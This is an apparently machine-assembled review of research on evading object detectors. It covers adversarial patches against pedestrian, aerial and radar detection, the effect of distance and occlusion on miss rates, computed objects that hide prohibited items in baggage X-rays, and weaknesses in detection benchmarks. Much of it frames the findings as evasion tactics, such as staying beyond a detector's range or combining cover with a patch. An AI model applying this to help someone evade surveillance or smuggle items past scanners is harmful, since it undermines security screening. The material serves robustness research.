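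Cheng and colleagues simulated the camera and the air more accurately and reported that the resulting patterns were effective at varying distances. They tested the patterns on YOLOv5, Deformable DETR and Mask R-CNN, a proposal detector that also outlines each object. The broad areas of colour that worked best close up differed from those that worked best far away. This makes a pattern for all distances harder to find, but their results suggest that one exists. An operator therefore can't assume that the weak long-range results of earlier patches are a property of the detector.

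### Targets seen from above

Targets are often small in overhead images. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tested patches on aircraft in DOTA, a collection of satellite and aerial images. They cut the images into tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and ran YOLOv2 on each. They measured average precision (AP) using YOLOv2's detections on the unaltered tiles as the reference.

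| Patch pasted on the aircraft | AP, random noise | AP, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the box's width and height | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| One tenth of the box's width and height | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Pattern computed for the larger size, used at the smaller size | 94.0% | about 70% |

The larger patch almost eliminated detection, but plain noise of the same size caused about half as much loss. The smaller patch covered 1% of the aircraft's box and still lowered AP by 56 points more than noise did. A pattern computed for the larger size and then shrunk had less than half that effect. As with Cheng and colleagues' pedestrians, a pattern works less well at a size it wasn't computed for.

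These results concern how much of the aircraft the patch covers. Greater distance doesn't change that share, but it reduces the number of pixels in both the patch and the aircraft. On an aircraft 60 pixels across, the smaller patch would have only 36 pixels. The study doesn't split its results by aircraft size, so it can't show whether the patch still works at that scale. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), which tested patches placed beside objects, also found that larger patches had more effect.

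Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested ten detectors with patches that covered the same share of every aircraft. They also compared patterns of 50 × 50 and 150 × 150 pixels, which the software resized to fit each aircraft. The table shows six of the detectors, each tested with a patch computed on that detector.

| Detector | AP, random noise | AP, 50 × 50 pattern | AP, 150 × 150 pattern |
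|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 18.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 77.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 26.2% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 86.5% |

The finer pattern has nine times as many pixels, but it was more effective against only two of these six detectors. Attacks on aircraft apparently don't depend much on fine detail, so having few pixels may limit a patch less than the difference between 100 and 10,000 would imply. Alternatively, resizing may have removed the extra detail before the detector received the image. Lian and colleagues also photographed scale models from different distances, but they published those results only as example pictures.

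The same study placed patches next to aircraft and left out the noise control because such patches don't cover the target. The control is still necessary because even random patterns beside a target can reduce detection. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 car detector with a 256 × 256 input. In digital tests, random patterns around the car lowered mAP from 56.2% to 27.3% without covering it. A computed pattern lowered mAP to 7.5% in the same place and to 6.0% on the roof.

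Woo and Lee also report results for printed patches, filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. They divide the average objectness score with the patch by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. For roof patches, the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 from the building, and 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 from the drone. The attack looks weaker from the greater height, but the location, cars and lighting also differed. Woo and Lee cite a 2022 study by Du and colleagues in the results table, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

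Whether a patch hides a car depends on the car's original objectness score as well as the ratio by which the patch lowers it. At a ratio of 0.34, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.31, which is still above a threshold of 0.25, but a score of 0.6 falls to 0.20, and the detector misses the car. The same patch could therefore fail on a clear car but hide a small or blurred one that starts with a lower score.

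Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that it collects while moving. In principle, its resolution doesn't get worse with distance, so staying far away may not make a ship smaller in the image. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, digitally dimmed ships in a computed pattern in 256 × 256 radar images. The share of ships that a YOLOv5 model missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%.

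That study reports misses and false alarms separately. mAP fell 61 percentage points, from 97.9% to 37.2%, while the miss rate rose only 37 percentage points. False alarms rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image, which probably explains part of the difference. The test used 100 images and didn't separate small ships from large ones. The researchers also propose a physical version of the attack but didn't test it.

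### Why keeping a distance can be the cheapest evasion

Van Lier and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between distance and a computed attack. Without an attack, moving from 1,000 to 4,500 metres lowered mAP from 0.86 to 0.10, a loss of 88%. At 1,000 metres, the attack lowered mAP from 0.86 to 0.09, a loss of 90%. Moving farther away doesn't require the detector's internal parameters or a way to alter the video before it reaches the detector, both of which the attack needed.

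The undisturbed scores at long range probably also overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers trained it on frames from the videos and then tested it on all frames, including close neighbours of the training frames. It would probably have scored lower on a vehicle or landscape that was not in its training data.

For people on foot, the distances are much shorter. None of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested with a phone camera detected pedestrians reliably beyond about 41 metres. Someone who stays farther away than that doesn't need a pattern to evade these models, so they can avoid wearing odd clothing that a guard might notice.

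If a camera can see to 80 metres but its detector is reliable only to 40, three quarters of the ground in view is beyond the detector's reliable range, because area grows with the square of distance. The operator may see people there on the screen and assume that the software would detect them.

Distance protects a target only while it can stay far from the camera. A person who has to reach a door near the camera must eventually come close. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, going from 40 to 20 metres away takes about 13 seconds, which gives a camera recording 25 frames per second more than 300 chances to detect them. In overhead surveillance, the aircraft's operator largely chooses the distance, and a parked vehicle can't move away.

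A pattern might delay the detection of someone who has to approach. Testing this would require measuring the distance at which the detector first finds the target with a computed pattern, with a plain patch of the same size, and with no patch. The patch studies above report success rates at fixed distances or give no distances, so they don't show how much warning time an operator would lose.

### What higher resolution and tiling recover

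An operator can recover some of the lost range by giving the detector more pixels. Shrinking the example camera's frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide makes every target a third as wide and tall. A detector that finds people out to 20 metres in the smaller frame might find them out to 60 at full resolution, if it needs the same number of pixels and the lens preserves enough detail. Enlarging an image beyond what the camera recorded adds no information about the target, although it spreads the target over more grid cells.

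Full resolution means nine times as many pixels, and computation in most of a grid detector rises in proportion. It rises faster in the original DETR because the encoder compares every position with every other, so nine times as many positions means 81 times as many comparisons.

Tiling divides the frame into pieces and runs the detector on each one, as Adhikari and colleagues did with their satellite images. This keeps the detector's normal input size and the camera's full detail. Neighbouring tiles must overlap by at least the size of a small target, or a border could cut the target in two. With 640 × 640 tiles and an overlap of about 60 pixels, the example frame needs eight tiles. A person very close to the camera may not fit in one tile, so the operator would also run the detector on the shrunken frame, for nine passes in total.

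Running the detector nine times per frame takes more computation and can also produce more false alarms. At the same rate per pass, the 900 false boxes an hour in the earlier example become 8,100. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce that number, but the distant targets that tiling was meant to recover would then clear the threshold by less. Processing fewer frames per second reduces both computation and false alarms, but gives the detector fewer chances to find someone who is only briefly in view.

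A longer lens avoids the extra passes. Doubling the focal length doubles every target's width and height in pixels, but the camera then covers only about a quarter of the scene, so the operator needs more cameras or has to know where to point the one available.

More pixels also help the attacker, because they show the pattern in more detail. On the person 30 metres away, a patch half as wide as the body covers about 11 pixels in the shrunken frame and 100 at full resolution. In the earlier test on Faster R-CNN, halving the size of attacked images removed most of the main attack's effect, so returning to full resolution could bring back some of an attack's effect. Adhikari and colleagues' patches worked on tiles at full resolution, so tiling alone doesn't stop a patch on the target. Tiling should help against a pattern elsewhere in the scene, because a detector processing one tile isn't affected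 by anything in another.

Running the detector on both the tiles and the shrunken frame may be harder to evade than running it on either alone. A distant person might appear clearly only in a tile, while a patch that works in a tile might lose its detail in the shrunken frame. An evader would therefore need a pattern that works at both scales. Cheng and colleagues largely overcame this conflict between short and long distances, so the combination would not rule out an attack. None of the studies here tested it.

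## What happens when the target is partly covered?

A person can evade a detector by standing partly behind a parked car, without computing a pattern to fool it. A patch worn on the chest also covers part of the wearer, so some of its effect may come from the covering rather than the pattern. To separate the two, a tester has to know how often cover alone causes misses.

### How cover alone causes misses

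Cover hides body parts that would have raised the detector's score. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) studied detectors trained on the CityPersons street dataset and found that they missed people significantly more often when any one joint was out of view. A typical case was a pedestrian behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car, with only the head and upper body showing. An obstacle that hides the ankles often hides the knees too, so it is hard to tell from these results how much each joint matters.

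The object covering a target also adds its own features. Faster R-CNN's second stage resamples each candidate region to 7 × 7 cells. In the earlier street example, a car hid the lowest 40% of a person. If the candidate region is a box around the person's whole body, nearly three of the seven rows describe the car. In a crowd, the extra features come from other people. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows maps of a baseline detector's responses in which neighbouring pedestrians merge into one blob, and people behind obstacles produce a weak response or none. These maps are examples from a paper that promotes a different detector, so they don't show how common the problem is.

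In a crowd, whether the duplicate filter deletes a correct box depends on how much of the person behind is showing. Suppose two people of the same size stand one behind the other, and the person at the back shows on one side. If that person's visible fraction is *v*, the boxes around the two full bodies have

IoU = (1 − *v*) / (1 + *v*)

With an overlap limit of 0.5, non-maximum suppression deletes the weaker box whenever the visible fraction *v* is below one third. Raising the limit to 0.7 keeps the box for anyone with *v* above about 0.18, but it also leaves more duplicate boxes for the same person in the output.

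A detector that boxes only the visible part of the person at the back avoids this deletion, because that box doesn't overlap the one in front. But the box may then fail the evaluator's test, because if it fits the visible part exactly, its IoU with the full-body annotation equals the visible fraction. The person behind the car had a visible fraction of 0.6, which passes when the evaluator requires an IoU of 0.5. If the car hid 55 of the person's 100 rows of pixels instead of 40, the IoU would be 0.45, and the same evaluator would record a miss.

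### Miss rates by visible fraction

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) collects published CityPersons results for people at least 50 pixels tall. Each result is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels, from 0.01 to 1 per image.

| Detector | At least 90% visible | 65–90% visible | Less than 65% visible |
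|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| NOH-NMS | 6.6% | 11.2% | 53.0% |
| RepLoss | 6.3% | 13.4% | 52.9% |
| PRNet | 6.8% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Beta R-CNN | 6.4% | 10.3% | 47.1% |
| BGCNet | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| APD | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | – | – | 36.9% |
| F2DNet | – | – | 32.6% |

For the seven detectors with complete rows, the average miss rate rises from 6% to 10% when cover hides up to about a third of the body, and to 49% when it hides more. The last band has no lower limit on visibility, so it can include people who barely show. It also includes everyone whose visible part is so small that a box around it alone would fail the IoU test, so some of these misses may be boxes that a guard would accept.

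Two two-stage detectors, Cascade R-CNN and F2DNet, have the lowest miss rates in the last column. This is only weak evidence that a second stage helps detect partly covered targets, because Beta R-CNN also has two stages and its miss rate was 47.1%. Papers also define heavy occlusion differently, so the miss rates may not be comparable. The newest detector in the table dates from 2022.

*Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a similar gap. A detector missed 27% of the "largely occluded" pedestrians in the KITTI driving benchmark and 3% of the visible ones. The occluded pedestrians were slightly farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so distance may explain a little of the difference.

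Feifel and colleagues also used pixel outlines to work out what was hiding people in the CityPersons validation images. They counted 364 people behind objects, 438 behind other people, and 130 behind both. The duplicate filter can therefore affect the detection of more than half of the partly hidden people. They report miss rates only for people in clear view, so we can't tell from the study which kind of cover causes more misses.

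It is hard to go unnoticed without cover. The researchers trained 44 detectors and tested them on 348 unobstructed people within about 22 metres, near enough to be in danger from a car travelling at 30 km/h. With the confidence threshold set to minimise misses in this group, no detector missed more than one person, but even the detector with the fewest false alarms produced 0.48 per image.

### How much of a patch's effect is covering?

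The random-noise patches that Thys and colleagues and Adhikari and colleagues used as controls give only a rough answer, because a busy texture may disturb a detector even if nobody has optimised it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, a preprint from October 2026, instead uses a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place to define a conditional attack success rate (cASR):

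cASR = (1 / |*G*|) × Σ *fᵢ*, summed over the images *i* in *G*

*G* is the set of images in which the model still locates the person despite the grey patch, and |*G*| is the number of those images. For each image *i* in *G*, *fᵢ* is 1 if the model fails to locate the person when the computed patch replaces the grey one, and 0 otherwise. Locating the person requires the usual IoU of at least 0.5.

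Suppose a test has 100 people as targets. The detector finds 80 of them under the grey patch, and 30 of those 80 under the computed patch. The computed pattern has hidden 50 of the 80 people who were detectable under the grey patch, so the conditional success rate is 62.5%. If the other 20 stay hidden under the computed patch, the ordinary success rate is 70%, which includes 20 people whom the grey patch would also have hidden. Subtracting those 20 points gives 50%, which understates the pattern's effect because it is a share of all 100 people, when only 80 were left to hide.

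An operator needs both the grey patch's miss rate and the conditional rate to work out the overall risk. With a grey-patch miss rate of 20% and a conditional rate of 62.5%, the overall miss rate is 20% + 80% × 62.5% = 70%. The conditional rate excludes people whom cover alone would hide. Many of them probably had low scores to begin with, as small and half-hidden people often do, so the metric may leave out the targets that matter most here.

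The preprint gives enough information to estimate the grey patch's effect on two models across 999 street images from the Waymo driving dataset, though it doesn't tabulate the patch's miss rates. MiniCPM-V 4.6, a small vision-language model, located about 510 people with no patch and 366 with the grey patch. The computed pattern then made it miss 9.6% of those 366, or about 35 people. For this model, the grey patch reduced the number of people located about four times as much as the pattern did. InternVL3-2B, another small vision-language model, located about 276 people with no patch and 305 with the grey patch, so the patch seems to have helped it slightly.

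### Eleven models with the same control

The preprint tests eleven models: three detectors with a fixed list of classes, three detectors guided by language, and five vision-language models small enough for onboard computers. The researchers computed a separate patch for each model with full access to its parameters, using 1,324 photographs of exactly one person each. They pasted each patch onto people in 331 other photographs. The patch was half as wide as the person, so it would cover 10% of a 40 × 100 pixel box filled by a person.

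The failures fall into three kinds: the model produced no box, put a box on the patch, or put a box somewhere else. The table has a column for each kind, and the three add up to the conditional success rate, apart from rounding. The last column gives the conditional rate on the Waymo images.

| Model | Type | cASR | No box | Box on patch | Box elsewhere | cASR, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
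| YOLO11s | Grid | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | Grid | 65.3% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Transformer | 61.9% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World | Grid, language-guided | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Transformer, language-guided | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.1% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Transformer, language-guided | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% | 40.2% |
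| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 39.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 9.6% |

Covering can't explain these rates, because every person counted was detectable under the grey patch. Some of the effect could still come from the patch's busy texture, since the grey patch was plain. A second control using a noise patch would have measured that.

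The models differ more within each type than between types. YOLO-World and YOLO11s are both grid detectors, yet the attack succeeded four times as often against YOLO11s. But the ranking depends on the confidence threshold. The researchers used the usual thresholds for each group, 0.5 for the fixed-class detectors and 0.3 for the language-guided ones. With all six at 0.1, the two Grounding DINO models become the hardest to evade, with attack success under 5%, while the rate against YOLO11s is still 67.2%. Neither set of thresholds gives a fair ranking, because different models' scores aren't on the same scale and the test doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that filled the image with boxes would do well.

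A small part of the test set, 41 photographs, shows people in T-shirts with adversarial patterns that other researchers had computed against older detectors. Without a new patch, each of the eleven models found at least 95% of these people, so the old patterns had little or no effect on these newer models. With patches computed for the model being tested, the attack succeeded on every person that YOLO11s, YOLO26s and InternVL3 had found with the grey patch in place, but on only 2.5% of those YOLO-World had found.

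### A missing box or a misplaced one

How a vision-language model failed depended largely on its output format. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 begin each box with a special symbol. An attack that makes this symbol unlikely removes the whole box, and more than 96% of these two models' failures were missing boxes. The other three models write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always give an answer, so the attack could only move the box. Stricter scoring therefore affects the two groups differently. Raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-VL's failure rate from 20.1% to 95.6%, but InternVL3's only from 57.7% to 62.8%.

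*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* argues that a missing box is the least dangerous failure, because the software that receives the output can tell that something went wrong. This is true for a robot told to find a person who is known to be there, but not for a street camera, where an empty output is normal and looks the same whether the street is empty or someone has evaded the detector. A box on the patch would help the guard by drawing attention to the person carrying it. The "no box" column is therefore the best measure of evading surveillance. By that measure, Grounding DINO Base failed on 29.9% of people instead of 54.9%.

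The kind of failure also changed with the images. On the Waymo street scenes, which the researchers hadn't used to compute the patches, InternVL3's missing boxes fell from 56.7% to 4.6% and its misplaced boxes rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. The three fixed-class detectors still failed mostly by producing no box.

The low rates for the models that write coordinates as text may overstate their robustness. The attack worked by making a box less likely to appear, which suits models that begin each box with a special symbol but may suit the others poorly. A different objective might do more damage to them. The rates also depend on how the request is worded. With the same patch, rephrasing the request raised MiniCPM's rate from 9.2% to 42.7% and lowered LFM2.5-VL's from 14.3% to between 1.3% and 2.3%.

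The experiment has other limits. The researchers added every patch digitally and didn't print any. They tested only white-box attacks, so the rates don't show how well a patch would transfer to an unknown detector. Each image contained one person, which rules out the crowd effects that cause many ordinary misses. None of the eleven models is a proposal detector, so the results can't show whether a second stage helps against a patch once cover is accounted for.

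### Concealed items in baggage X-rays

Cover works differently in an X-ray image, because the rays pass through most objects instead of stopping at the first one. A ray that enters a material of thickness *x* with intensity *I*₀ leaves it with intensity

*I* = *I*₀ e^(−*μx*)

where *μ* depends on the material. When objects overlap, their effects multiply. Suppose a knife lets half of the rays through and a laptop lets a fifth through. Alone, the knife appears at 50% brightness against a background of 100%. Under the laptop, it appears at 10% against 20%. Its outline is still in the image, but the difference in brightness has shrunk from 50 points to 10. The visible fraction therefore isn't a useful measure here, and X-ray datasets sort images into levels of difficulty instead.

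| Dataset | Part of the test set | What the images contain | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPIXray | Level 1 | Items with little or no overlap | 922 |
| OPIXray | Level 2 | Items with partial overlap | 548 |
| OPIXray | Level 3 | Items with severe or full overlap | 306 |
| PIDray | Easy | One prohibited item | 9,482 |
| PIDray | Hard | More than one prohibited item | 3,733 |
| PIDray | Hidden | Deliberately hidden items | About 5,000 |

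*Occluded Prohibited Items Detection* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes OPIXray, a dataset of baggage X-rays containing five kinds of cutting tool. Software inserted the tools into real scans, as airports do to make training images for inspectors. The dataset therefore tests detectors on overlap with ordinary clutter, not on deliberate concealment. The accuracy of two grid detectors, SSD and YOLOv3, fell significantly as overlap increased. Wei and colleagues also built DOAM, an add-on that emphasises edges and materials, which X-ray images preserve even under heavy overlap. DOAM helped most at the higher levels of overlap.

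PIDray comes closer to testing concealment. It covers twelve kinds of item, including guns, knives and handcuffs, and *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) describes its focus as deliberately hidden items. Its "hard" images are those with several prohibited items, so only the "hidden" part tests concealment. Even for that part, researchers placed prepared items at random in volunteers' bags, according to *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection* (2021). A smuggler who could try several arrangements against a detector might hide items better.

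A model that separates overlapping objects well doesn't necessarily detect hidden ones well. *Prohibited Items Segmentation via Occlusion-aware Bilayer Modeling* (2025) presents a model designed to separate overlapping objects. On an extended version of PIDray, the model scored 0.9 percentage points higher overall than the next-best model but had no clear advantage on hidden items. The paper suggests that a rival model did well on these because it filters X-ray images specifically for hidden objects, whereas the new model relies on a simple region proposal network.

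### Computed objects in luggage

In *X-Adv* (USENIX Security, 2023), Liu, Guo and colleagues tested whether computer-designed objects in a bag could make a detector fail on a prohibited item nearby. X-ray scans remove most surface colour and texture, so a printed patch would have little effect. The attack relies on the objects' shape and position. The table gives mAP on OPIXray for white-box attacks, with plain objects as a control.

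| Detector | No added objects | Plain objects | Computed objects | Share lost to computed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.23% | 61.46% | 19.20% | 73% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.92% | 53.05% | 23.33% | 64% |
| DOAM | 74.02% | 67.79% | 23.05% | 69% |
| LIM | 73.07% | 66.44% | 22.46% | 69% |

DOAM and LIM are designed for X-ray images, but they lost about as much mAP as the general detectors. DOAM's attention to edges and materials helped with ordinary overlap but gave little protection against objects computed to deceive it. With plain objects as a control, the four detectors lost between 8% and 18% of their mAP. The control is imperfect because the computed objects had optimised positions as well as shapes.

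All four detectors use the same backbone, VGG-16, so the experiment also helps compare grid and proposal detectors. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the attack did more damage to SSD than to Faster R-CNN. But objects computed on SSD reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 54%, while objects computed on Faster R-CNN reduced SSD's by only 37%. Both differences were in the same direction on HiXray, a second dataset. The 2020 comparison on ordinary photographs showed the same imbalance in transfer.

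AP fell proportionally most for items that were already hard to detect. SSD's AP fell from 37.82% to 1.46% on its hardest class and from 92.49% to 44.48% on its easiest. Laptops, which fill much of an X-ray image, were almost unaffected in HiXray. Both results fit the idea that an attack succeeds more easily on items the detector could only just detect without it.

The main attack tried to make the detector assign wrong labels, but a knife labeled as the wrong kind of knife still sets off an alarm. When Liu and colleagues changed the attack's goal to hiding items from DOAM, mAP fell less, to 38.82% rather than 23.05%. But at a confidence threshold of 0.8, DOAM missed 1,632 of about 1,780 items, compared with 1,274 under the main attack. The attack that would help a smuggler more therefore reduced mAP less. The paper does not report how many items DOAM missed at that threshold without an attack,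 and such a high threshold would cause some misses by itself.

The researchers also used a version of DOAM to design physical objects, made them, and scanned 80 arrangements with a commercial machine. They ran their own detectors on the scans because they had no access to the machine's detection software.

| Position of the objects | mAP, DOAM | mAP, LIM | mAP, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objects | 91.35% | 96.20% | 95.35% |
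| As computed | 33.16% | 29.46% | 24.67% |
| Slightly shifted and rotated | 50.97% | 51.38% | 57.38% |
| Random | 76.17% | 77.26% | 75.57% |

Small movements removed much of the effect, and the contents of a real bag move whenever someone picks it up. A smuggler would also have to get past human inspectors. Liu and colleagues expect this to be difficult, but they didn't test it.

Little work has followed up on these attacks. Cani and colleagues list fifteen public X-ray datasets, and only the one from *X-Adv* includes adversarial images. They compared ten detectors on six datasets, but did not include that one.

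### Cover and pattern together

An evader can stand behind a car and also wear a patterned shirt. Measuring the combined effect would require testing the same people with several different fractions of their bodies visible, and at each fraction testing them without a patch, with a grey patch and with a computed patch. None of the studies here did this, but two came close.

The October 2026 preprint varied the patch's width from a quarter of the person's width to all of it. On a person in a 40 × 100 box, the patch would cover between 2.5% and 40% of the box. The conditional success rate generally rose with patch size, though not at every step. But a larger patch both hides more of the person and shows more of the pattern, so this result doesn't show what happens when something else covers part of the person.

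*X-Adv* placed either a plain metal rectangle or a computed object directly on top of the prohibited item. The rectangle reduced DOAM's mAP from 74.02% to 49.48%, and the computed object reduced it to 25.28%. The rectangle therefore caused about half as large a drop. Because the computed object was also 56% larger in area, covering alone may account for more than half of its effect.

Combining partial cover with an adversarial pattern could work well, because a car in front of someone already brings their detection score close to the threshold, so the pattern doesn't have to lower it as much. But the car may also cover the pattern. Suppose a person is 100 pixels tall and wears a patch 20 pixels high at the centre of their body. A car that hides the lowest 40 rows of pixels leaves the whole patch visible, but one that hides 55 rows leaves only a quarter of it visible. The person could wear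 the patch higher, but Thys and colleagues' patch tended to fail when it was off-centre.

X-ray data could provide a first answer without a new experiment. Liu and colleagues ran their attack on OPIXray, whose test images are labeled by overlap level, but their tables group the results by item type. Grouping them by overlap level instead would show whether the computed objects work better or worse on items that clutter already obscures.

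## Why do standard benchmarks fail to predict performance against an evader?

A comparison of 61 detectors found little evidence that those with higher mAP on COCO are harder to evade. COCO mAP may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a street camera's detector, although buyers will probably compare it first because most developers publish it.

### Sixty-one detectors under attack

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), by researchers at the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, presents two benchmarks. One is for software that labels every pixel of an image (semantic segmentation), and the other, DetecBench, is for object detectors. The detectors range from Faster R-CNN to recent detection transformers and language-guided models. The researchers wanted three measurements of each:

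- mAP on ordinary COCO images
- mAP under attack, taking the lower score from two white-box attacks, BIM and PGD
- mAP on degraded images, taking the lowest score across 23 kinds of degradation, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression

Both attacks may change each pixel by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. BIM starts from the original image and repeats one small step 20 times:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *α* × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))

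Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps and *L* is the detector's error. The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, depending on whether raising or lowering that value increases the error. With *α* at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel can reach the limit of 0.031 in four steps, and the later steps refine the pattern. PGD differs only in that it starts from a randomly disturbed copy of the image.

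The researchers first describe a "weak positive correlation" between clean and attacked mAP, then conclude in the same subsection that there is none, and repeat that conclusion in their summary table. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, because even a correlation of 0.3 would mean that clean mAP accounts for only 9% of the variation in attacked mAP (0.3² = 0.09).

A few detectors did well on both measures, including DDQ-DETR, GLIP, DINO and RTMDet, but only with large backbones. (The researchers also list MM Grounding DINO here, yet they write later that they lacked the computing power to attack it.)

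Under FGSM, however, a cruder attack that takes one step instead of 20, most detectors with higher clean mAP also kept higher mAP. Clean mAP therefore seems to predict resistance to a weak attack better than to a thorough one.

Part of the explanation may be that the thorough attacks were too strong to reveal differences between detectors. If an attack pushes every detector's score close to zero, the remaining differences are too small to correlate with scores on clean images. This happened in the segmentation half of the study, where attacks with the same per-pixel limit made almost every model fail. When the researchers instead limited the total change across the image, segmentation models with better clean scores held up better. The main detector comparison uses only the per-pixel limit, so a gentler attack might have shown a stronger link there too.

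DetecBench's appendix groups the detectors by how they produce candidate boxes. Detectors with learned queries had the highest mAP on clean images, but apart from a few with a large Swin transformer backbone, they did no better than the other groups under attack or on degraded images. TOOD, a grid detector, did fairly well under attack with a Swin backbone but was among the worst with ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone. This fits the earlier evidence that the backbone can matter more than the detector family. The appendix describes RetinaNet, a grid detector, as two-stage, so we can't use its groups to tell whether grid or proposal detectors are harder to evade.

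Its results by target size cover clean images and images degraded by fog or low light, but not attacks. In all three cases, detectors with higher overall mAP also had higher mAP on small objects, so the researchers analysed only overall mAP. A buyer can use this to work out which detector is best on small targets, but not how many small targets it misses or how well it finds them under attack.

BIM and PGD are also only loosely related to hiding. In this study they were untargeted, so they raised the detector's error in whatever way was easiest. In one published example, PGD made Deformable DETR report objects that weren't there, while blur and fog made it miss most of the real ones. Both failures lower mAP, but only missed objects help an evader. The researchers chose generic attacks because these work on every design without changes, and they acknowledge that such attacks may not expose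 weaknesses specific to detection. A detector's rank in DetecBench therefore doesn't measure how easily a person could hide from it.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a detector finds 80% of targets, and 5% of the targets then adopt a method that always hides them. Recall on those evaders is zero, but if the detector would otherwise have found 80% of them, its overall recall falls only from 0.80 to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. A buyer might mistake that four-point drop for the difference between two versions of the same product.

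Recall averaged over all targets can also be higher for the detector that is worse at finding evaders. Suppose detector A finds 80% of ordinary targets and no evaders, while detector B finds 75% of ordinary targets and 60% of evaders. If 5% of targets are evaders, average recall is 0.76 for A and 0.74 for B. B scores higher only if evaders make up more than about 8% of targets. COCO consists of everyday photographs in which hardly anyone was trying to evade a detector, so A would score higher on it.

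Averaging over classes hides even more. COCO's mAP weights its 80 classes equally, so if a detector with an AP of 0.80 for people stopped finding people altogether, its mAP would fall by only 0.01. Anyone buying a detector to find people should therefore ask for its AP on that class.

A benchmark also averages over the conditions in its images. If condition *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the targets and has a miss rate of *mᵢ*, the overall miss rate is

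Σ *wᵢ mᵢ*

An evader can seek out the condition with the highest *mᵢ*, however small its *wᵢ*. The usual headline score on CityPersons gives zero weight to some of the conditions most useful to an evader, because it leaves out everyone who is more than 35% hidden. The seven detectors compared earlier missed an average of 49% of those people.

### Large, isolated objects

The same detector can look fragile or robust depending on the make-up of the dataset. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-guided detectors, most in several versions, on images degraded with pixelation, simulated air turbulence or motion blur. It measured relative robustness, the score on the degraded images divided by the score on the originals. A detector that falls from 50 to 30 mAP has a relative robustness of 0.6. The study includes no attacks, so it is relevant here only for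 what it shows about datasets.

Under strong pixelation, relative robustness was about 0.6 on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets. This was nearly twice the value on COCO or LVIS, which labels COCO's photographs with 1,203 object classes.

| Dataset | Objects of 32 × 32 pixels or less | Images with only one object |
|---|---|---|
| ODinW-13 | about 10% | about 50% |
| COCO | about 42% | about 12% |
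| LVIS | about 58% | about 38% |

Within COCO, pixelation impaired the detection of large objects less than that of small ones. Almost all the detectors were highly robust when an image contained a single object, but robustness began to fall with more than three and levelled off at around ten. Pathak and colleagues conclude that ODinW-13 can give a false impression of robustness because its objects are often large and isolated. The datasets also differ in subject (ODinW-13 includes lobsters and jellyfish), so object size and number may not explain the whole gap.

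Pixelation almost guarantees the result for size. At the strength used in this comparison, the software shrinks an image to a sixteenth of its width and height, then enlarges it to its original size. This leaves a 32 × 32 target with the detail of 2 × 2 pixels and a 160 × 160 target with the detail of 10 × 10. A target loses detail similarly when it moves 16 times farther away, although it also becomes smaller in the frame.

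Pathak and colleagues found that overlap between objects made hardly any difference to robustness. This is compatible with the CityPersons results, where miss rates rose steeply with cover, because the two studies measure different things. Relative robustness leaves out any difficulty that existed before the degradation. If a detector's score falls from 80 to 40 for people in clear view and from 40 to 20 for half-hidden people, its relative robustness is 0.5 in both cases, even though it does much worse on the half-hidden people both before and after. Pathak and colleagues also measure overlap by the IoU of two objects' boxes, which is the same for the person in front as for the person behind. Their finding is therefore not evidence against cover helping an evader.

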